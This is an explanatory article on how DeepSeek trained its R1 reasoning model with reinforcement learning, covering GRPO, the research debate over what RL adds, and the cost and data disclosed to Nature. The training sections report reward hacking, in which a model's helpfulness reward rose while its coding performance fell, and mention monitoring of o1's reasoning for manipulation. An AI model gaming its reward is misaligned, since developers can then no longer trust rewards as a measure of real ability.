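# DeepSeek-R1: reasoning through reinforcement learning, and the 2025 Nature paper

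## What is DeepSeek-R1, and what part did Liang Wenfeng play in it?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working, sometimes at great length, before it answers. On tests of mathematics and competitive programming, it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced the previous September. In September 2025, the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on how DeepSeek had made R1. The corresponding author was Liang Wenfeng, the hedge fund manager who founded and leads DeepSeek.

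A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it only to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, and the result is called a base model. If someone types "What is 17 × 24?" into a base model, it may produce 408, or it may produce "What is 18 × 25?", because many web pages list one exercise after another. The base model behind R1 is DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters.

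Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate them. For example, the answer to 17 × 24 might be written as "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408." The intermediate steps are a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. SFT is dependable, but a person or another model has to produce the examples, and the model learns whatever problem-solving methods they use.

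Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without worked examples. Suppose the model writes eight answers to 17 × 24. A program compares the last line of each with the correct result, 408, and gives a reward of 1 to the answers that match and 0 to the rest. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. The reward doesn't depend on how the model got to 408. But if answers that split the multiplication into parts are correct more often, the model will gradually learn to split multiplications without being shown how.

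A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, examine it or train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. The training data may still be private. People in the industry often call such models "open source", and Liang does so in interviews.

### What OpenAI had shown and what it held back

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 by comparing it with the company's earlier model GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when the researchers took the most common answer out of 64 attempts. OpenAI attributed the gain to large-scale RL on the model's chain of thought. It also published two plots showing that accuracy rose with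 the amount of RL during training and with the time the finished model spent on each question. The second plot mattered because it meant that developers could improve accuracy after training by letting the model write for longer.

The announcement did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training questions. Users could not read o1's raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said this was partly for safety. It wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of, for example, manipulation of the user, so it could not train that text to look acceptable, and it did not want to show the public text that had not been trained this way. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason, since a rival with access to the chains could have used them as examples for SFT.

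Other laboratories therefore knew that RL had worked, and roughly how well, but had to guess at the rest. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists some of their guesses, including neural networks that score each step of an argument and search methods borrowed from game-playing programs. DeepSeek judged that none had matched o1 in general reasoning.

### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, and entered Zhejiang University at 17, according to Fortune (2025). He received a master's degree in information and communication engineering there in 2010, started a small investment firm in 2013, and two years later founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded using machine learning, with friends from college. By 2021 it was managing about 100 billion yuan and had become one of the larger owners of AI hardware in China. Yu (2023) reported in *The Madness of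 High-Flyer* that the fund set up an AI company in 2019 and built a computing cluster with 1,100 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train neural networks. Two years later it built a second cluster, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for 1 billion yuan.

Liang told Yu that investment alone would have needed only a few cards, and that High-Flyer acquired the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. When ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, the firm already had about as many as people in the field thought necessary to train a large model from scratch. In May 2023 it named its new, separate organisation for that work DeepSeek.

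Yu's article appeared in Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business-news outlet 36Kr, and was Liang's first public interview. He said the company's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches the full range of human abilities. He was drawn to AGI because it was probably among the hardest things left to attempt. He also wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking is essentially a process of language, in which case a language model might grow into something like a human mind. He conceded that he could probably not find a commercial reason for the work. Venture capitalists had been wary of it because they wanted products and a way to cash out.

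Liang was at first a little guarded about openness. He told Yu that DeepSeek could share "most of our training results", so that even a small app could use large models cheaply and a few companies would not monopolise the technology. By July 2024, when Waves interviewed him again, he had a fuller argument, translated in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that secrecy gives only temporary protection in a fast-moving field, and that OpenAI's had not stopped others from catching up. In his view, the lasting advantage is a team that knows how to innovate, and such a team loses nothing by publishing and earns the respect that attracts good researchers. He also thought it was time for Chinese firms, after thirty years of building applications on other people's inventions, to contribute some of their own. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI and the French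 company Mistral had done, he said it would not.

In 2024 DeepSeek was free to act on what Liang told journalists, because High-Flyer funded it and no outside investor was waiting for a return. Its record up to then was consistent with his statements. DeepSeek had released its V2 model openly in May 2024, along with a paper on its design, and had priced it low enough to start a price war among Chinese developers. ChinaTalk also noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not safety.

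### The release of January 2025

DeepSeek published two full-sized models together. The researchers made R1-Zero, the experimental model, by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no SFT beforehand. It reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed languages within one answer. They trained R1, the version for general use, by alternating SFT and RL.

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside them, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made these by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It started from open models in Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. The distilled models performed well for their size. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 63.6% for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

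In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The preprint gives the figures for this comparison, some of which follow. The o1 figures are for the December 2024 version, which did somewhat better than the one OpenAI announced that September.

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics, % solved | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics, % solved | 97.3 | 96.4 |
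| Codeforces | programming contests, rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | practical programming tasks, % correct | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The phrase is fair for mathematics and programming contests. The AIME difference is about a tenth of one problem on a fifteen-problem paper, too small to put either model meaningfully ahead. R1 was some way behind o1 in practical programming and far behind in recalling facts. DeepSeek did not run o1 itself because access from mainland China was difficult, so the researchers copied OpenAI's published scores. The table therefore compares each company's measurements of its own model.

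DeepSeek released R1 on unusually loose terms. It put the weights under the MIT licence, a standard licence that permits commercial use without application or fee. It had previously used its own licence, but the Chinese press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, explained that non-standard licences were a burden on developers. DeepSeek also changed its user agreement to allow customers to train other models on R1's outputs, and it let them see the chain of thought, which OpenAI had declined to do with o1. The software developer Simon Willison doubted whether DeepSeek could put an MIT licence on the two models built on Llama, since Meta's own licence covers the originals.

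Not all scientists regarded R1 as a conceptual advance. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo called it comparable to the strongest model in the field and praised its efficiency. But he did not rank it with backpropagation or the Transformer, the training method and network design that modern language models depend on.

On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost $589 billion in market value. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore called this the largest such loss in US stock market history, about twice the previous record of some $279 billion, set the September before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gives the same figure and reports that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, while the chip companies Arm and Broadcom and the software company Oracle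 each lost more than 10%. Fortune put the losses across the US market at over $1 trillion. Investors worried that if a Chinese start-up could match OpenAI cheaply, the industry might need fewer of Nvidia's chips than they had priced in, though they could not check that day how cheaply DeepSeek had really done it.

### What Liang did, and what others did

Press coverage that week presented R1 as Liang's achievement. He is formally linked to it because he submitted the preprint, and the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives his address for correspondence. But the corresponding author, who answers to the journal and to readers, is often the head of a laboratory, so the role is poor evidence of who had the ideas.

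The January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* lists Liang as a contributor but not as a core contributor. DeepSeek credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with creating R1-Zero. Junxiao Song proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm that DeepSeek used for both models. DeepSeek attributes none of these central technical steps to Liang.

His place on the longer list may well reflect real technical work. Waves wrote in 2024 that he spent his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher, and people in the industry told the outlet that he had a better grasp of detail than his front-line staff. Nobody has published what he contributed to R1 itself. His larger contribution came earlier. He used a hedge fund's money and chips to support research with no planned product, chose AGI as the goal, hired mostly recent graduates and gave them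 considerable freedom. An important component of V2, a way to reduce the memory a model needs, began as one young researcher's personal interest, and Liang then gave it a team and several months. He also committed the company to publishing its research. Otherwise, outsiders would know about as little of R1's training as they did of o1's.

### R1 in late 2026

R1 is no longer a leading model. DeepSeek's V4 and open-weight models from other companies have superseded it. In a ranking by the research group Epoch AI, one of the six distilled models, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B*, stood 5th of 105 at its release and has since dropped to 139th of 257.

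In June 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside funding, including some 20 billion from Liang himself. A transcript of his May meeting with investors leaked in July. According to Feng (2026), Liang repeatedly spoke in it of "restraint" as a company principle, which he connected with open models and low prices. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was angry enough about the leak to pause a further funding round, which, if true, suggests that much of the transcript is genuine. The remarks are more commercial than those of 2023. In the translation by The Low Down, a business newsletter, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek is a company and has to survive, and that selling access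 to its models could support it if technical progress stopped. ChinaTalk observed that the possible dangers of AGI did not come up in the four-hour meeting.

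## How did reinforcement learning teach the model to reason?

Over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers still disagree about whether the model acquired new ways of reasoning or became much more reliable at ones it already had. Later experiments suggest that either can happen, depending on how much harder the training problems are than those the base model can already solve.

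### How GRPO works

In each training step, DeepSeek took 32 questions and had the model write 16 answers to each. A program gave every answer a reward. GRPO then converted the reward into an "advantage", a measure of how well the answer did compared with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87, because success was rarer. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no signal, so the model learns nothing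 under GRPO from a problem it never solves.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and spread them over 16 successive updates, so by the later updates the model was no longer quite the one that had written them. For each answer, the algorithm computes a ratio ρ, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With A for the advantage, the answer contributes

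min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. If ε is 0.2, a right answer contributes nothing extra once it has become 20% more probable. In R1's first RL stage DeepSeek set ε to 10, which is very loose. A right answer had to become eleven times as probable before the limit applied, and the formula never limits wrong answers at that setting. DeepSeek found that a tight limit threw away the signal from many tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, while too loose a limit could make training unstable.

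Training also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, a saved copy from earlier in training. The penalty is x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability of an answer divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the saved copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

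GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm for language models. PPO compares an answer's reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model, which estimates the full answer's reward from a partly written one. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions are also unreliable for long answers, because the model being trained may write a wrong step and correct it much later. GRPO needs no value model because it compares each answer's reward with the group's mean reward instead.

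DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO once the researchers tuned one parameter. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it takes less computing power and needs less tuning.

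### The R1-Zero run

R1-Zero could earn two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program applied a fixed check, either comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running the model's code against a set of tests. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, before the answer. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, but no advice on how to reason.

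This restricted what R1-Zero could practise on. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, but DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. A reward model, a neural network that scores answers, might have widened the range, but DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in long training runs. In reward hacking, the model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to fix such flaws would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

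The researchers also tried process reward models, which score each step of an argument. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They concluded that the benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

The simple rewards were enough to improve R1-Zero's reasoning. It finished training with a score of 77.9% on the AIME, where the average human competitor scored 37.8%, and it reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek found that ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent.

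*DeepSeek-R1* goes too far in attributing the growth in answer length solely to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The word "wait", which had been rare, became much more common around the same time. A rising count of such words is also weak evidence that the model checks its work more, because longer answers contain more of most words.

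The method needed a capable base model. In early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning started to improve results at 32 billion parameters.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero followed instructions poorly, and its output was hard to read. DeepSeek made R1 in four stages and saved a version of the model after each.

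1. **Cold-start SFT (Dev1).** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and the researchers kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, rewrote them in a conversational first-person style. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate them.
2. **RL (Dev2).** This used the same method as R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
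3. **SFT on about 800,000 samples (Dev3).** Some 600,000 were correct reasoning answers from the previous stage's model. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek started again from the base model for this stage.
4. **Final RL (R1).** This combined program-checked rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
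|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % solved | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high-school olympiad), % solved | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, % correct | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| ArenaHard (general requests), score | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The cold start made the model much better at general requests, but its AIME score was 19 points below R1-Zero's. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of cold-start examples. The second stage recovered most of that loss. The last stage improved mathematics only slightly, but it raised the ArenaHard score by almost 17 points.

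That last gain needs some caution because the final stage of training rewarded something close to what ArenaHard measures. In ArenaHard, a version of GPT-4 compares pairs of answers and picks the better one. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made using ArenaHard's prompt format. There is independent evidence that people liked R1's answers, though. In January 2025, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models.

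R1 never matched R1-Zero's scores on CNMO or GPQA. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered R1's scores, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow. But the table can't isolate the cause, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. For example, R1-Zero could write answers twice as long during the last fifth of its training.

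DeepSeek tested one of the changes, the language-consistency reward, separately. This reward is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, language mixing got steadily worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematical accuracy was about the same either way, and programming accuracy was slightly lower with the reward.

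The helpfulness reward model caused more trouble. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell, a clear case of reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, which limits reward hacking by keeping this training short. The company says that scaling up RL on tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, is still an open problem.

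### Distillation against direct RL

The six distilled models learned from the same 800,000 samples, by SFT alone. To test whether a smaller model could do as well without distillation, DeepSeek applied more than 10,000 steps of RL to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The resulting model solved 47.0% of AIME problems, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 40.2%, against 57.2% for the distilled model.

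Training a small model to imitate a strong one therefore took less compute and worked better than applying RL to the small model directly, but someone still has to train the strong model first. DeepSeek did not apply RL to the distilled models it released, although it expected that doing so could improve them substantially.

### Did RL create the ability or draw it out?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether gains like the one from 15.6% to 77.9% show that a model has learned something new. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If RL gives a model new abilities,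 the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually did not teach the model to reason. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 450 steps and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. The share it solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They found the same pattern in other model families and in programming and visual problems. In another comparison, a Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

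A base model could get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found that the base model had produced a valid solution for five of six problems. They also compared six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only small differences. By contrast, a distilled R1 model beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned methods the base model lacked.

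This is good evidence that RL, as researchers commonly applied it in early 2025, mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. It is weaker evidence about R1-Zero, which Yue and colleagues did not test. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and their own training runs were far shorter than DeepSeek's. They left open whether RL on a larger scale could overtake the base model. Greater reliability is still very useful in practice, since someone without an answer key cannot pick out the one correct answer among 256.

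Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 problems from MATH. They found that, before any RL, the model already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha!" and went back over its work, the same habit that had impressed many readers of the preprint. RL made the habit more common in R1-Zero, but its answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

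They also found a possible flaw in GRPO. In the version they analysed, the algorithm divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The model can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias by giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

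Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed about the same and wrong answers became much shorter. Answers still grew longer as the reward rose, so the bias explains only part of the growth. It is also unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the equation in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

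Other groups soon reproduced the general effect. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero as the first thorough replication of RL on a base model with a large increase in answer length. But many replications used Qwen models, which makes their results harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when they gave it only the question, and 0.0% when they used R1-Zero's prompt. If training starts from that prompt, much of the apparent improvement may come from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

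DeepSeek partly agrees with its critics. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, it says that the pretraining data, some of it written by other AI models, contained many examples of reasoning, so the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. To rule out copying from reasoning models, DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1 came out. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version. The ability is therefore unlikely to have come from o1's outputs, but it could still have come from solutions written by people.

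People outside a company can't tell exactly what data its commercial base model was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL on problems within that range raised the success rate on the first attempt but not over 128 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only some of the time, raised both success rates. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues argue that the earlier studies disagreed because their problems differed in difficulty relative to what their base models had learned.

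RL can fail when the problems are too hard for the model. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. All three could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts. After RL, two of the models still solved none, as expected if every answer in a group earns zero. The third improved from 0% to 48% with one attempt per problem. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL.

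Qu then gave the models 100 worked examples of combined operations before RL. For one of the two that had failed, RL then raised the success rate over 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so it was solving problems that had been practically out of reach. Qu also cites work by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL taught models to combine skills they had learned only separately, and by Bansal and colleagues, who found gains over many attempts when they applied RL directly to unfinished base models. The models were small and the tasks mostly artificial, but the results show that RL can extend what a model can do when it occasionally succeeds by chance.

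DeepSeek-V3-Base succeeded far more often than that, solving 15.6% of AIME problems on an average attempt before any RL. A large part of R1-Zero's improvement could therefore be greater reliability on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. To show new ability, a study would need to find problems that R1-Zero can solve but the base model fails in hundreds of attempts, and none of these studies made that comparison.

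## What did DeepSeek disclose to Nature's reviewers about cost and data?

DeepSeek said turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000, and told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. The cost figure is believable but covers only a small final part of the work. The denial is also plausible, though outsiders can't confirm it because DeepSeek has not released the full training data.

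### What changed between the versions

Eight referees examined the paper, and *Nature* published their reports together with DeepSeek's replies. Two of the referees have since discussed the paper in the press: Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, and by toning down language that made the model sound human.

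The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* omitted the training cost and the number of questions and answers used in each training step. The final text includes both, along with scores for the intermediate models and the following breakdown of the questions used for RL and the examples used for SFT.

| Subject | RL questions | SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 |
| Programming | 17,000 | 211,129 |
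| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 |
| General requests | 66,000 | 177,812 |

The programming figure for RL may be too low, because the accompanying text lists 17,000 competition questions and 8,000 bug-fixing problems. Another laboratory could follow the method but could not repeat the run without the same questions. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the paper as opaque about its training data and hard to reproduce.

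DeepSeek also slightly softened its claims about what RL had done. In the first version, it wrote that R1-Zero's habits of checking its work "arise spontaneously". In the revised conclusion, it wrote that they "appeared to emerge organically" and that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. This is closer to the view of critics who think RL mostly draws out what the base model can already do.

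R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 71.0% in the first version of the paper to 77.9% in the revised one, and its score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, rose from 73.3% to 75.8%. The main text does not explain either change. DeepSeek may have first tested an earlier copy of the model, since Epoch AI inferred from the first version's graphs that the run lasted about 8,000 steps, whereas the final text describes 10,400. But R1-Zero's scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are identical in both versions, which would be unlikely if DeepSeek had retested a later copy on every benchmark. It may have updated only some of the results.

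R1 beat R1-Zero by 8.8 points on the AIME in the first version's figures. The gap is only 1.9 points in the revised figures, so R1's extra training added little to its performance on that exam.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $294,000

DeepSeek calculated the cost of each part of the work by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on it by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Work | Chips × hours | Chip-hours | Cost |
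|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating SFT data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Including R1-Zero in the total makes sense because DeepSeek used solutions it generated to start R1's training. But some press accounts attributed the whole sum to the shorter R1 run. CTV News, carrying a Reuters report, gave the cost as $294,000 and said that R1 had trained for a total of 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $82,000. DeepSeek's own account is also slightly inconsistent, since it describes the R1 run as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days would be 96 hours and would add about $16,000.

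The base model cost far more, about $6 million according to Scientific American. Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek's earlier technical report that pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the same rental price. The 147,000 chip-hours in the table are under 6% of those pretraining hours. It is therefore misleading to compare $294,000 with the "much more" than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in 2023 for training foundation models. A fairer figure for DeepSeek would be around $6 million, which still excludes salaries, failed runs and experiments.

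The total also excludes trials that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips, using a model with about 30 billion parameters, before scaling up. Reuters reported this as the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s, which the United States had barred Nvidia from exporting to China in October 2022. High-Flyer's A100 cluster was already publicly known and had been built before the ban. A more serious dispute concerns the H100, a stronger chip under the same ban. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the controls began, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The cost table can't settle this dispute because it covers only the final runs.

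Soon after R1's release, before DeepSeek had published a figure, Epoch AI estimated that all the training after V3 cost about $1 million, and thought this was equally likely to be too high or too low. The disclosed cost is less than a third of that. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote, so it used the settings from DeepSeek's earlier work, which were 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. Over 8,000 steps, that makes about 524 million answers. The actual settings were 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each over 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million.

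Epoch AI assumed about a hundred times too many answers for R1-Zero but overestimated the cost of that run only about fivefold, so each answer must have cost about twenty times what Epoch AI assumed. Long answers are a likely reason. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, and some chips may have sat partly idle while the longest ones finished.

Nobody outside DeepSeek has audited the 198 hours it disclosed for training R1-Zero, but the figure passes a rough check. Training involved 650 rounds of generating answers. Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the answers would take about 143 hours if at least one answer in every round reached the maximum length. That leaves 55 hours for scoring the answers and updating the model, which is reasonable.

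### What went into the base model

According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and added no synthetic data (text generated by a model for training). But DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI models, so V3-Base may have picked up some knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's output in the last phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

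Web data can also contain test questions, so a model may remember the answers instead of working them out. DeepSeek removed any passage that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its mathematics questions for RL and SFT only from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter misses text that restates a problem in different words, as a forum post might. The 2024 AIME took place months before V3-Base's data ended in July 2024, so the training data could have included such posts about its problems.

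The 2025 AIME is a better test because students sat it after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1 and R1's own 79.8% on the 2024 exam. R1's small drop suggests that memorised answers explain little of its performance, although new competition problems often resemble old ones. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Kambhampati objects more broadly that it is generally impossible to tell from a fixed set of questions whether a model is reasoning or remembering.

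### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

In January 2025, the media reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, could have saved DeepSeek a lot of work. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-written text from the web.

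The dates support part of this defence. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, two months after the cutoff for V3-Base's training data. If DeepSeek's cutoff date is right, the web pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 but not from o1. R1-Zero then learned by RL from its own answers, with no worked examples to copy.

R1 is a harder case because its training did include examples. DeepSeek says its own models wrote the reasoning examples, but that it reused part of DeepSeek-V3's supervised fine-tuning data for general tasks. A denial about the reasoning examples does not establish where the V3 data came from.

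OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, which made copying harder but did not prevent it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. DeepSeek could in principle have done something similar, but the Shanghai paper is not evidence that it did.

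DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1 came out, is also relevant to the dispute. The model trained with RL also outperformed Alibaba's instruction-following version on the newer 2025 AIME, solving 18.1% of the problems compared with 4.6%.

This supports DeepSeek's claim that the method works without o1's reasoning, but it can't show what DeepSeek trained R1 on. It also doesn't rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already on the web. The comparison would be cleaner if DeepSeek had reported the base model's score before RL, since the instruction-following version was trained differently.

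Tunstall said he could not be completely sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method had persuaded him that DeepSeek probably didn't need them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Both judgements seem fair, because a paper can show that a method works, but ruling out an undisclosed source of data would take access to DeepSeek's files or OpenAI's records of who used its models.

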